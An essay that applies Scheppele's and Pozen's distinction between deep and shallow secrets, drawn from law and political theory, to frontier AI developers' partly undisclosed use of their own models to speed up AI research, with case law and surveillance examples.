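# Deep and shallow secrecy in undisclosed AI acceleration

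## What is a deep secret, and how is depth measured?

A deep secret is one whose keeper hides even its existence from outsiders. A shallow secret is one that outsiders know someone is keeping, although they do not know its content. Scholars of law and politics have drawn this distinction since the late 1980s, at first for disputes between private parties and later for governments. It also bears on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. They now use those models to speed up their own research, and they publish only part of what they know about the effect. How deep a secret is this acceleration, and can it be legitimate?

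In this report, internal AI acceleration means that the AI systems a developer uses in-house speed up its own AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes such research as a pipeline in which people come up with ideas and choose among them, design experiments, run them, and analyse the results. A model can do part of the work at each step, such as writing and debugging the code for an experiment, watching a long training run for signs of failure, or looking for patterns in the results. If it does enough of this, the same staff get through more research in a month and the next model arrives sooner.

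Outsiders see the models that a developer releases, and see them late. The research happens inside the company, sometimes with models that nobody else can use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at two leading developers worry about what their employers have built but not yet released. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between in-house and public models to widen, partly because a release takes legal, safety and product work that in-house use does not, and partly because the same few months' delay leaves public models further behind when progress is fast.

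Access to the models would not settle the matter either, since the effect on research shows up mostly in company records of how researchers spend their time, where the computing power goes and what employees say about their own output. Chan and colleagues name just two quantities that outsiders could feasibly start to estimate from public sources, the distribution of computing power and the number of researchers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) concludes that policymakers and the public lack the visibility they would need to measure the risks of in-house use, let alone govern them. Even outsiders whom a company invites in may be unable to publish much of what they see. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined acceleration at Anthropic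 in 2026 using internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

### Keepers, targets and citizens

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the terms "deep" and "shallow" in a few pages of *Legal Secrets* (1988), a study of how common-law courts decide when one person must disclose information to another. The fullest later treatment, the legal scholar David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010), starts from her definitions. Scheppele defines a secret as a piece of information that one party, the keeper, intentionally conceals from another, the target. Its depth depends on what the target knows or suspects.

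Pozen illustrates this with an office example. An employee knows that her boss held a closed-door meeting last week to discuss her performance, but not what anyone said there. What happened at the meeting is a shallow secret. If she did not know that there had been a meeting, the same information would be a deep secret. She can ask about it, investigate, or decide that it is not worth the trouble only if she knows the meeting took place.

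A secret is shallow if the target suspects it, even without being sure. Sources differ, however, on whether the target must actually suspect. *The Law's Secrets* (Marx, 1990), a review of Scheppele's book, draws the line at whether the target suspects a secret. Another review, *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law* (Saks, 1990), refers to secrets that the target *would* suspect. In Pozen's version, the target of a deep secret is not aware of it and has no reason to be. The difference affects how to classify a secret when the target has every reason to suspect it but has simply not thought about it. This matters little in an office but a good deal when the target is a whole population, because most people are not paying attention to most things.

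Depth also does not depend on how many parties conceal the secret. Marx lists Scheppele's three forms of concealment: the simple secret, which A keeps from B; the secondhand secret, which A has told B and B keeps from C; and the conspiracy, in which A and B together keep something from C. Each can be deep or shallow. In one case in the book, the seller of a house did not tell the buyer that the taps ran dry between seven in the evening and seven in the morning, which the court treated as fraud. One person kept this secret without elaborate precautions, yet it is a clear example of a deep one, because a buyer who tried the taps during the day would have no reason to suspect a problem at night.

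The political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson applied the distinction to the state in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), with citizens in the place of the target. They call a state secret deep when citizens do not know that it exists, and shallow when citizens know that officials are withholding a piece of information but not what the information is. They also call a course of action a shallow secret if citizens know or suspect that certain officials are considering it but do not know what the officials decided. Kitrosser's *Secrecy and Separated Powers* uses nearly the same definitions for disputes between the US Congress and the president.

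This has practical consequences for anyone who uses the US Freedom of Information Act to demand government records, because a requester has to say what they are asking for. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) explains, from the requesters' side, that it is hard to ask for information you don't know exists, and much easier to pursue a secret you have already glimpsed.

### Deep does not mean closely guarded

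Scheppele uses "deep" differently from ordinary English, where a "deep secret" is usually one that somebody guards carefully and "deep secrecy" can just mean a lot of secrecy. Pozen gives the example of a 2006 *New York Times* editorial that complained of the "deep secrecy" surrounding Congress's conference committees, where members of both houses settle the final text of a bill. The committees may well have been too secretive, but the secret was shallow in Scheppele's sense because the editors knew that the committees met behind closed doors.

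The US intelligence budget is also a shallow secret. The government has protected its details for decades, but everyone knows the budget exists and many people know roughly what it covers. Pozen also mentions the surprise birthday party, which is a deep secret, at least until the guest of honour notices something. It is kindly meant, and only the discretion of a few friends protects it. Depth therefore has no fixed connection with how much the keeper cares about the information, how he hides it, or whether he is right to hide it. Scheppele thought deep secrets presumptively unjust, but that is a further claim that needs its own argument.

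### Three faults in the older definitions

Pozen accepts the distinction and finds the definitions too simple in three respects.

Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree. Although the terms "deep" and "shallow" imply a sharp division, he uses them as rough names for the two ends of a continuum. At one end, the target has no clue, and no means of getting one, that someone is withholding an immense body of information from her. At the other, she knows all the surrounding circumstances and can guess the content and confirm it. Most cases lie somewhere between. For example, if an employee overhears the words "her review" through a door, or merely notices that her boss avoids her in the corridor, it is unclear whether the secret has become shallow.

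He also objects to the assumption that a secret has one keeper and one target. That assumption suits a contract, where a seller knows something that a buyer does not. But a government is made up of many offices with different duties and loyalties, and some of them may be keeping a secret from others. The target is also hard to identify. A covert policy meant to harm a foreign leader targets that leader in the everyday sense, but the government carries it out in its citizens' name and with their taxes, so they may claim a right as citizens to know about it. Their claim will often be stronger than the leader's.

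Pozen calls the remaining difficulty the problem of specification. A secret's depth depends on how the secret is described, and the same facts can be described broadly or narrowly. If the description is general enough, hardly any secret is deep. For example, every employee knows that her boss will assess her at some point, so last week's meeting about her is no great surprise when described as "my boss is assessing me". It may be a complete surprise when described as "my boss met three colleagues on Tuesday to discuss me".

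Whether a secret is deep can depend on how it is described, even when no government is keeping it. Saks retells *Laidlaw v. Organ*, a case that the US Supreme Court decided in 1817. During the War of 1812, a British blockade left Laidlaw's company in New Orleans with a warehouse of tobacco it could not sell. Organ learned before the rest of the city that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty, and he bought the tobacco at the wartime price. A day later the price rose by 30 to 50 percent. Laidlaw tried to cancel the sale, but the Court held that Organ had no duty to tell him the news. Organ's secret was shallow if described in general terms, since any merchant in a blockaded port knows that wars end and that somebody will hear of it first, but it was deep in its specifics, because Laidlaw did not know that somebody already had, or that it was Organ.

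Pozen admits that he has no general solution to the problem of specification, but he offers a way of measuring depth that at least makes the choice of description explicit.

### Four measures, and a plot to kill a prime minister

In Pozen's invented running example, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plans to assassinate a foreign prime minister, and nobody outside the agency and a few White House offices has any reason to suspect it. To show that such a plot is plausible, he cites the US Senate committee that in 1975 described the CIA's leading part in several real ones. The secret's depth depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they learn it.

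One measure of a secret's depth is how many people know that it exists, whether or not they know its content. The fewer they are, the more opaque the secret is to everyone else, which is part of what it means for a secret to be deep. The number also affects whether the secret lasts, because each additional person may let something slip, and people who each hold a fragment can compare notes. Suppose the United States is secretly plotting to kill a foreign prime minister. The president announces that the country will remove the prime minister "by any means necessary", or a newspaper reports that the government is weighing some covert action against some foreign leader. Neither statement mentions a killing, but thousands of people can now list likely methods and victims, and before long one of the lists will include the plot. A deep secret tends to become shallow as more people learn that it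 exists, and then to stop being a secret as more people try to work out its content. Pozen infers these tendencies from how groups pool information, not from a count of secrets that leaked.

**What sorts of people know.** If only the CIA's leadership and a few White House officials know of the plot, their small number helps protect it, and so does their similarity. Intelligence officers have similar training and aims, and they are good at concealing things. Suppose three lawyers from the Department of Justice then learn that some sort of assassination is being prepared. They can endanger the plot more than thirty additional intelligence officers would, because although they too serve the president and care about national security, their main job is to enforce the law, and an executive order forbids assassination. They will probably object, and if nobody listens, they may take the objection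 to other officials, who then also know.

Pozen says that a secret becomes shallower as more *types* of people know it, though he concedes that there is no neat formula for telling one type from another. This is the least exact of his measures, but it is the one that explains why he expects deep secrets to come more from the executive branch than from Congress, where each party has something to gain by exposing the other.

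A secret is shallower to the extent that people know someone is concealing information from them, grasp its general outline, and know how they might find out the rest. How much people know about a state secret nearly always varies across the population. A few officials know the content, some others could discover it, and most people could not, so the same secret is deep for some and shallow for others. Asking whether "the public" knows is therefore a simplification, although often an unavoidable one.

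Pozen's central idea here is *notice*, meaning whether what people already know has prepared them for the possibility of the hidden thing. Citizens can have notice of a secret without knowing its content. For example, a published executive order sets out how the US government classifies documents. Anyone can learn from it that classified documents exist and how they come to be classified, though not what any of them contains. Public rules of this kind, which some theorists consider necessary for secrecy to be legitimate, make secrets less deep.

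Public rules reduce the depth of some secrets more than others. Americans expect their government to send undercover agents among foreign terrorists and to classify the agents' names, so they have had notice of this in any reasonable sense. Other activities may be far outside what anyone imagined when the rules were made, or may even be things the public believes it has forbidden. For example, Americans know that the CIA runs covert operations without announcing them, but they can also learn that a published order prohibits assassination. Anyone who trusts that order will rule out the assassination plot, so the rule makes the secret deeper. Pozen concludes more generally that illegal programmes will tend to be deeper secrets than legal ones, because people assume that officials obey the law, and that programmes will also be deeper secrets when officials actively deceive the public about them.

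The shallowest secrets on this measure are open secrets, which everybody knows a great deal about but the government does not confirm. Pozen's example comes from Stalin's Soviet Union, where everyone understood that certain acts could send a person to a labour camp, yet no published code listed them. The Communist Party wanted people to know this because fear kept them obedient, but it did not want an official list that critics at home or abroad could examine. This secret was odious as well as shallow, so "shallow" should not be read as a term of praise. An open secret can damage a government's legitimacy as badly as a deep one, though in a different way.

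**When they know.** Time affects depth indirectly, because a secret may start out extremely deep and become shallower as more people learn more about it. Any judgment of its depth therefore applies to a particular period. Pozen thinks the most important period is the one in which outsiders could still influence the decision. If the CIA kills the prime minister on Monday and the whole world learns of it on Tuesday, the plot was still a deep secret, because by then outsiders could no longer influence the decision. He allows that a delay is sometimes the better policy, because early publicity would wreck a legitimate plan. But a good reason for the delay does not make the secret shallower. Depth depends on whether people learned of the secret while the decision was still open and, if they did not, on how long afterwards they learned of it.

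### The definition that results

Pozen combines these measures into a new definition. A government secret is deep if a small group of similarly placed officials conceals its existence from the public and other officials, who therefore cannot learn about, check or influence what the group does with the information. It is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that the government is withholding relevant information from them and have some ability to estimate what it is. A programme is an extremely deep secret if only the unit running it knows it exists, and an extremely shallow one if the public knows all but a few details. It lies somewhere in the middle if the executive has told Congress and the courts but not the public.

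This definition puts more emphasis than Scheppele's on what the target is in a position to do, and less on the target's state of mind. It also lets us rank secrets that the older definitions treat alike. If the public knows about neither of two programmes, but the government's own lawyers and the opposition's members of a congressional committee know about one of them, that one is the shallower secret.

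The definition has gaps. Pozen sets no weights on his measures, and they can disagree. A plot known to five hundred intelligence officers is shallower by number than one known to a spy, a judge and a senator, but deeper by variety, and the article gives no way to decide between the two measures. Some secrets also fit neither half of the definition well. From the newspaper report about an unspecified action against an unnamed leader, citizens learn that there is a secret but get almost nothing from which to estimate its content, and they cannot yet do much about it. Despite what he says about continuums, Pozen keeps a fairly clear line between shallow and deep secrets, since the public always knows that a shallow secret exists but does not know that a deep one does. The four measures therefore grade secrets on either side of a line that is still essentially Scheppele's.

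### The bomb and the radiation experiments

Whether a secret counts as deep or shallow depends on how it is described, which makes some wartime secrets hard to classify. Gutmann and Thompson give the radiation experiments that the US government carried out on human subjects during the Second World War as an example of a deep secret. Pozen questions this. Congress had publicly declared war and the president was visibly directing the war effort, so everybody knew he would devise military measures and keep some of them from the enemy. If the experiments served the war, they were among the secret measures that everybody expected. They should then be shallow by Gutmann and Thompson's own test, under which a secret is shallow as long as citizens suspect certain officials of considering a course of action.

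Pozen does not accept that result, and neither would most people. He supposes that Gutmann and Thompson called the experiments deep because their content was so unexpected. The technology was new, and the decision to try it on human beings was shocking. By contrast, the public knew that there was a list of German cities to bomb, and although the list was secret, a citizen could have made a fair guess at it. Nothing she knew about military secrecy would have led her to suspect radiation experiments on people.

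The depth of the atomic bomb secret also depends on how the secret is described. As a programme to develop more effective weapons, it was shallow, because the public would have been surprised if a country at war had no such programme. It was deep if described as a programme to build a weapon from nuclear technology, which hardly anyone anticipated. Pozen states this second point as an assumption and qualifies it, saying the programme was unpredictable "at least to non-experts". Depth therefore varies with the outsider's expertise as well as with the description. How many people knew of the bomb project, and how much they knew, is a separate question.

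Pozen's treatment of notice gives some protection against making any secret shallow by describing it vaguely enough, which would make the distinction worthless. He argues that smaller decisions can remain deep secrets inside larger public ones, as long as what people know of the larger decision has not given them *meaningful* notice of the smaller. Much then depends on what counts as meaningful. Pozen remarks in passing that the American people might have felt differently about declaring war if they had known that the decision could unleash such devastating weapons. This suggests a rule, which he does not himself state, that the right description is the one at which the information would change what outsiders decide. Knowing that the army was working on better weapons would have changed no citizen's mind about the war, but knowing that it was working on a bomb that could destroy a city might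 have. The rule is not mechanical, since people will disagree about what would have changed whose mind, but evidence can bear on that disagreement.

Internal AI acceleration can likewise be described at different levels of detail. It is no secret that developers want AI to do AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as expecting an automated AI researcher by 2028. How much AI speeds up research at a given company is a more specific fact, and how far its models already design and build their own successors is more specific still. Knowing about the ambition gives outsiders some notice of these facts but does not reveal them. A legislator who would do nothing if AI progress were a tenth faster than two years ago might act at once if it were ten times faster, but she cannot tell which is the case just from knowing that AI companies use AI in their research.

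## Why are deep secrets thought worse than shallow ones?

Scheppele objects to deep secrets because, as the office example illustrated, only someone who knows that a secret exists can decide whether to search for its content. Pozen adds that the target of a perfectly deep secret can't protect herself beforehand or get even afterwards, however careful or clever she is. Scheppele concludes that deep secrets are presumptively unjust, and that the law should forbid them and make the keeper disclose unless he has a compelling reason not to.

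This conclusion rests on a theory of legitimate law that draws on the philosopher John Rawls. Scheppele asks which rules rational people would agree to before they knew which side of a dispute they would be on. As Saks explains Scheppele's answer, such people would want above all to avoid ruin, so they would require disclosure of any secret that could cause a catastrophe. They would also avoid gambles when the stakes were substantial, so they would not want to be at the mercy of someone keeping a secret. They would generally allow shallow secrets, which leave them some means of looking after themselves. But they would require disclosure of even a shallow secret if the two sides started from such different positions that they did not have equal chances of discovering it.

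Economists of law have a rival account that does not depend on depth. Borden (2008), in *Mistake and Disclosure in a Model of Two-Sided Informational Inputs*, traces it to a 1978 article by Anthony Kronman. On this account, if a buyer who has searched for valuable information must share it with the seller, the seller takes the profit of the search and people stop searching, so the law should let the buyer keep quiet. Information found by luck needs no such protection, because incentives don't affect luck. Saul Levmore later argued that silence would not protect the buyer well enough, and that the law should even let him lie.

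*Laidlaw v. Organ*, the case of the tobacco and the peace treaty, fits Kronman's account if Organ put some effort into getting his news early. Borden reports a detail that supports Scheppele's account too. Before signing, Laidlaw's representative asked Organ whether there was any news that might raise the price, and the record does not show what Organ replied. A seller who asks that question has begun to suspect something, so the secret was shallower than it first appears, and the Court's decision is easier to square with her rule. Borden doubts that buyers need as much protection as Levmore would give them. He argues that where both sides have invested in information, a rule requiring a minimal truthful disclosure is as efficient, or nearly as efficient, as a licence to lie.

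In *Legal Secrets*, Scheppele compared her theory with the economic one using court decisions on fraud, privacy and implied warranties, and concluded that hers explained the decisions better. Marx was largely persuaded but wanted to know whether other readers, given both theories and the same cases, would sort the cases as she did. He also pointed out that her evidence that ordinary people hold these preferences consists of one psychological study and her own reflections. What rational people would agree to is therefore still mostly a matter of argument, though the simpler point about searching does not depend on it.

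### What the keepers lose

Pozen applies the argument to government and bases much of it on consequences. Any secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to criticise a policy. If the secret is shallow, they can still work out roughly what officials are considering and who is involved, and argue about what the officials should do. A deep secret prevents criticism altogether. Citizens then have only the officials' good faith to rely on, so dishonest officials have the most to gain from deep secrecy.

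The keepers of a deep secret also miss what outsiders could have told them. Suppose a retired diplomat knows that the prime minister in Pozen's assassination example would have a far more hostile successor. She has no reason to mention this to anybody in Washington, so the planners may never hear it. The keepers are also likely to reinforce one another's mistakes. The psychologist Irving Janis called it "groupthink" when the members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. A small circle of similar people with no outside critics is especially prone to this.

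The harm depends somewhat on what officials are hiding. When they hide that they are deliberating, they are more likely to decide badly, since nobody can intervene in time. When they hide something already done, such as money spent or troops deployed, they also leave everyone else with a false picture of the public affairs they are debating.

Pozen suggests, more tentatively, that a deep secret does no direct damage to trust while it stays hidden, but that if it comes out, people who had no warning will feel duped, and angrier than if they had known officials were withholding something. He also thinks that deep secrets may leak more often than one would expect. An official who objects to a shallow secret can argue with many colleagues without revealing its content, but one who objects to a deep secret has hardly anyone to talk to and may go to the press, as a Justice Department lawyer did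 over the Bush administration's Terrorist Surveillance Program. This qualifies Pozen's other claim, that a secret is safer the fewer people know it exists, because the relation may reverse for very deep secrets.

### Why frank discussion needs only shallow secrecy

None of this would matter much if officials needed deep secrecy to think clearly. The usual argument for secret deliberation is that people speak more honestly in private. Jimmy Alfonso Licon makes this argument in a review of Brian Kogelmann's *Secret Government* (2021) for the Independent Institute, an American think tank. Legislators behind closed doors can change their minds without looking unprincipled and make concessions without angering their supporters. They can also let their opponents point out flaws in a bill before it becomes law, which partisans find hard to do in public. Alexander Hamilton defended the closed sessions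 of the Constitutional Convention similarly, saying the noise of faction would have prevented any satisfactory result.

All these benefits come from hiding who said what, which officials can do without hiding that a discussion is taking place. The public knows that the justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in private conference, and Pozen observes that they seem to reason together well there. He grants that news of a meeting may set off speculation and bring political pressure. But those present can still speak freely as long as they trust that their words will stay in the room. Deep secrecy also hides the fact that a decision is under way, and officials do not need that in order to be honest with each other.

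Confidentiality may not even improve decisions, and Condon (2014) finds reason to reserve judgment on this in *Illegal Secrets*, an article about governments that hide their own lawbreaking. She notes that the law already withdraws protection from some confidential conversations. Legal privilege covers a client's talks with a lawyer about past wrongdoing, but not advice on how to commit a future crime.

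Privacy is no better a justification for deep secrecy. A tax office should keep each person's file confidential, but citizens are safer if they can read the rules on what information the office may collect and who it may share that information with. Pozen finds it hard to imagine what deep secrecy could do in a system for protecting privacy except violate people's privacy.

### Living in a world that others have arranged

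Some objections to deep secrets would hold even if the people keeping them always chose well. Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle cannot survive publicity, and officials often want a deep secret because the principle behind their action could not survive it.

Pozen's argument from autonomy concerns how people understand their own circumstances. If the CIA kills the prime minister in deep secrecy, the public learns that he is dead but not why. Some will attribute his death to chance. Others will settle on a wrong explanation and draw further mistaken conclusions from it, such as which of his rivals is dangerous or whether the region needs foreign troops. They have all also unknowingly paid for the operation and, as citizens, supported it. A shallow secret does less harm of this kind because people know not to treat the official account as complete,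 even if they don't know what the government did.

The argument from representation concerns who keeps the secret. Every group of officials represents the people incompletely, and each does so in a different way. Pozen infers that a decision is more democratic when more kinds of officials take part in it. If only a dozen intelligence officers know of the plot, a small and uniform group decides for everyone. If Justice Department lawyers also learn of it, they can apply laws that elected legislators passed, even though citizens still suspect nothing. Members of Congress would add another kind of representation.

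This gives a reason to prefer some hidden programmes to others, which Scheppele's argument about searching cannot do because the public has nothing to search for in any of them. But this argument less clearly supports publicity, since a committee of like-minded officials meeting in private is still small and uniform even if everyone knows about it. It most directly supports having a more varied group of people keeping the secret, whether or not the public knows of them.

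### The plot and the virus

Deep secrecy can be rationally defended, and Pozen gives two cases where it can. One is an assassination plot, which even a vague announcement could expose. Opponents at home might then delay it, and foreign officials would reinterpret odd events. Deep secrecy would deprive the CIA of outside advice, but Pozen remarks that it probably needs none about assassinations.

The other case is more sympathetic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, learns of a new virus in one part of the country. Its staff do not yet know how severe the illness is or how it spreads. If they announce what little they know, some people may take useful precautions, but others may panic, and those already infected may face stigma. The agency has a rigorous but unpublished internal procedure for such outbreaks, and it decides to say nothing for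 a while. If the virus turns out to be harmless to the wider population, the decision will look right.

In both cases the keepers gain time and freedom to act. They also avoid having to judge how much they can reveal before outsiders piece together the rest. Once information is public, the government can hardly take it back. These advantages explain why Pozen does not claim that deep secrecy always produces worse results.

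He argues instead that the defence needs two assumptions. One is that the keepers will reliably choose better means to a given goal than they would with more advice and supervision. The problems of lost information and groupthink discussed above make this doubtful, though it is more plausible for a brief operation by specialists than for a policy that lasts years. The virus case supports it less than it seems to, because the staff chose silence without knowing that the virus was harmless. If it had been dangerous, people would have lost days in which they could have protected themselves.

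Some historical evidence suggests that secrecy leads to bad judgment. Condon cites Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the sociologist and senator, who blamed excessive secrecy for serious American misjudgments of the Soviet threat. She also cites a 2004 Senate report, which found that too much secrecy and too little outside scrutiny had harmed the CIA's assessment of Iraq's weapons. But the public knew that the CIA was assessing both countries, so these examples count against secrecy in general and do not show that deep secrecy is worse.

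The defence also has to assume that the keepers are pursuing the right goals. The CDC may know better than anyone how early or late disclosure would affect public health. But its scientists have no more authority than other people to decide how much risk of panic is worth accepting so that people can judge the evidence and take their own precautions, because that is a question about values. By telling neither the White House nor Congress, the agency settles that question alone. It could have made the secret shallower, without starting a panic, by telling a few officials in both.

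This second doubt seems to me the harder one to answer, because better experts or a better internal procedure would not remove it.

The remaining argument is that officials may sometimes have to break the norms of openness to keep the country safe enough for democracy to continue. Pozen regards this argument from necessity as the best that a liberal democrat can offer. On this view, a deep secret is still an evil, but the lesser one. The argument is again about consequences, so it depends on the same two assumptions. It also lets the people who want to keep the secret judge what is necessary.

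Pozen admits that he infers his predictions about the consequences of secrecy from theory, and that they would be very hard to test. A researcher would have to measure the depth of secrets and the quality of policies, then estimate what would have happened if officials had hidden less. She could study deep secrets only after they had come out, and could never know how they compare with those still hidden. The sample may well be skewed. Deep secrets leaked by an angry insider are probably worse than average, but the ones that officials hid most carefully may be worse still, and nobody can say which effect is larger.

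### When people know and nothing changes

Condon accepts that deep secrets are dangerous but argues that shallow ones can be just as dangerous when they shield illegal conduct from courts and the public. Her main example is surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Newspapers revealed in 2005 and 2006 that the agency was intercepting Americans' communications without warrants, so the surveillance was arguably no longer a deep secret. But in her view, reform became a real prospect only after the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked details in 2013 of how the agency worked, including its collection of records of millions of Americans' phone calls.

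The problem of specification complicates this example. Condon notes that the bulk collection of phone records was separate from the programme exposed in 2005. The secret had been shallow for eight years if it is described as surveillance without warrants, but it was probably still deep for most people until Snowden's disclosures if it is described as a store of nearly everyone's call records. On the second description, reform became possible when a deep secret came out, as Pozen would expect.

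Condon's other evidence is harder to explain away. Scheppele values shallow secrets because the target can respond to them, but Condon shows how little a response may achieve. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), people who feared that the agency was monitoring them challenged its warrantless surveillance. The Supreme Court held that they had no standing to sue, partly because the programme's secrecy kept them from proving that the agency had monitored them. In another case that year, a federal judge let the government withhold its legal reasons for drone killings of suspected terrorists, even while describing its public defence of the killings as a "relentless public relations campaign". The public knew about the drone killings, but the government still chose which facts people would have when they judged them.

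Condon fears that people who repeatedly see this happen will give up on holding officials to account, or come to accept the conduct as normal. She bases the second fear on an experiment in which people supported torture more when the researchers presented it as existing practice. The experiment did not test secrecy, so she infers that link herself. She points out that, if she is right, a half-known programme can gain an acceptance that an unknown one cannot. In that respect, making a secret shallower could make matters worse.

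This objection weakens the ranking but does not refute it. Pozen says outright that some shallow secrets are highly problematic and some deep ones benign. His claim holds best when one compares the same secret with and without public knowledge that it exists. The people who sued over surveillance lost, but if no outsider had known of it, they could not have sued, and no newspaper or legislator could have taken up the matter. Knowing that a secret exists gives outsiders a chance to challenge it, but the value of that chance depends on whether a court, legislature or journalist can get any further.

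Scheppele's exception for unequal chances of discovery already allows for this. A citizen has nothing like an equal chance of finding out what an intelligence agency does, so by her reasoning many shallow state secrets should be disclosed too. A similar difficulty arises in commerce, where a trade secret normally loses its protection when a competitor invents the same thing independently or reverse-engineers it. In *Trade Secrets and Deep Secrets*, Dreyfuss (2024) identifies information that neither method reveals, such as the know-how for manufacturing crucial medical supplies. She calls these deep secrets, although a hospital that runs out of such supplies knows that the manufacturer has a way of making them.

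## Must the decision to keep a secret itself be public?

Some public policies work only if they are kept secret. Dorota Mokrosinska's *Necessary but Illegitimate* (2022) gives the examples of undercover policing and currency devaluation. A gang that knows where the police will place an agent will shut her out, and if a finance minister says he will devalue the currency next month, people will sell it today. But officials in a democracy act on citizens' authority, and citizens cannot approve or punish what they don't know about. Officials who ask the public to approve a secret risk losing the advantage they think the public would want them to keep. Dennis Thompson, in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), called this conflict a "Heisenberg uncertainty principle", by loose analogy with physics, where measuring a particle disturbs it.

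*Why states have no right to privacy* (Mokrosinska, 2018) sets out Thompson's argument that citizens' lack of knowledge causes two separate problems. The first is with authorisation, because a political decision is legitimate only if citizens authorise it, and they cannot authorise what officials conceal from them. The second is with accountability, because citizens cannot hold officials to account without knowing what they are doing and why.

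Thompson argues that officials may keep the content of a policy secret as long as they disclose that they are doing so. He calls this "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". The first-order secret is the concealed information. Officials must make public the decision to conceal it, their general reasons for doing so, and the procedure by which they adopt and run secret policies. Citizens may know, for example, that the intelligence services collect information on terrorist suspects, that the law lets officials classify it, and what grounds officials give, without knowing any suspect's name. Citizens can then support or oppose the practice and ask officials to defend it.

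As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on publicity, Kant's test of whether a principle could survive disclosure is hypothetical, so an official can apply it without telling anyone. Thompson asks for more than Kant because he wants actual publicity, but also for less, because only the fact of the secrecy has to be public and not the information it covers.

### Consent in three steps

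Pozen uses this idea to build a democratic defence of ordinary state secrets in three stages. At Time One, the people decide publicly how much openness to give up, and on what kinds of matter. At Time Two, officials keep a particular secret under that decision, and citizens cannot say whether they approve of it because they do not know what it is. They may have to wait until Time Three, when the secret comes out, to judge what the officials did. A devaluation can go through all three stages quickly. A public law lets the finance ministry change the exchange rate without warning, the ministry prepares the change in secret, and on the day it takes effect everyone finds out and can judge the minister's decision.

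Consent at Time One is never fully informed. Pozen still regards the arrangement as a victory for democracy, not just a concession to practical need, if the people expressly grant the power, officials use it faithfully, and someone reviews the results afterwards. People have good reasons to grant such powers. Most would want officials to withhold election results until the polls close, or to seal the records of young offenders so that they can start adult life without the stigma.

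The argument works because Gutmann and Thompson distinguish a general policy of secrecy from the particular secrets officials keep under it. Citizens can judge the policy in public while the secrets stay hidden. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, draws a similar distinction using criminal law. It is acceptable for a judge to issue a particular search warrant in secret, but secret rules about when the police may search would be intolerable.

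Pozen finds consent most convincing when a secret is general in character and its keepers sincerely and reasonably believe the public would want them to protect it. He finds it less convincing when the state withholds something from one person whose interests oppose its own. American prosecutors, for instance, must give a defendant evidence that might clear her, even if she has no way of knowing it exists.

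In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), Mokrosinska argues that a legislature which writes a freedom of information law decides, in the same law, what citizens may see and what the state may withhold. A case from Serbia gives some idea of how such public rules can work in practice. A Belgrade organisation used the Serbian law to ask the country's intelligence agency for classified information. The Information Commissioner ordered the agency to release it, and the agency refused. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights held that this obstinate refusal violated the right to receive information. The organisation could win because it knew that the agency held something, and because the Commissioner and then the Court could hold the agency to a public rule.

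### Can a people consent to deep secrets?

Officials who keep an ordinary secret often say the public would have agreed to it, and they may have some grounds for saying so. Pozen thinks this defence fails for deep secrets. An official who keeps a deep secret has much weaker grounds, because to find out whether people would agree, she would have to tell more of them about it, which would make the secret shallower.

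Pozen's more ambitious claim is that people could not meaningfully consent to deep secrecy even if officials asked them. A citizen at Time One can agree to officials doing things she will not know about. But if she agreed to things she could never learn about, check or influence, done by a small group of like-minded officials, Pozen argues that she would be giving up self-rule on those matters, since arguably nobody can rationally consent to future actions that she will not understand at all. He thinks a referendum would not help, comparing it to a vote to give up the right to vote. He also doubts that a statute permitting deep secrets could have limits clear enough to count as law.

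The United States has something close to a public rule that permits unannounced programmes. A federal commission on secrecy, whose 1997 report Pozen cites, described a category of "black" programmes. The category is public, but officials classify the existence and purpose of each programme in it.

Whether such a rule satisfies Thompson's condition depends on its limits. Suppose a statute allows an intelligence service to run unannounced programmes that intercept the communications of foreign armed forces, with a judge's approval, and to keep each one hidden for at most ten years. A citizen who reads the statute cannot name any programme, but she knows what sort of thing may be going on and can object to it. Suppose instead that the statute allows the president to run any unannounced programme she considers necessary. This version is just as public, but it defeats the purpose of second-order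 publicity because a citizen learns from it only that anything might be happening.

So Pozen is right about the open-ended statute. For the limited one, his claim comes close to being true by definition, because any rule specific enough for people to consent to also gives them notice, so the programmes under it are no longer fully deep. People sometimes agree to have things kept secret from them. Mokrosinska imagines asking a friend to keep the arrangements for her own birthday party secret from her, which gives him a right to do so, but she still knows that it is a party. Most of the disagreement about consent to deep secrets is therefore about how specific the public rule has to be.

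### A public statute and a secret decision to depart from it

The surveillance that the Bush administration later called the Terrorist Surveillance Program shows why the wording of the public rule is not enough. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which generally required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. Officials who ignored the requirement could face criminal charges. The court sat in secret and nobody told the targets, but anyone could read the statute and learn that the government ran secret wiretaps and on what terms, so this was a fair example of Time One.

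Immediately after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the administration began intercepting communications without warrants. As Manes describes it, the policy apparently violated the criminal prohibitions on domestic spying, and the administration got around them by secretly adopting new and aggressive interpretations of the law. It therefore hid from the public both whom it was listening to and its decision that the statute's ordinary procedure did not bind it. Citizens had consented to the first kind of secret in 1978, but they had never had the chance to consider the second.

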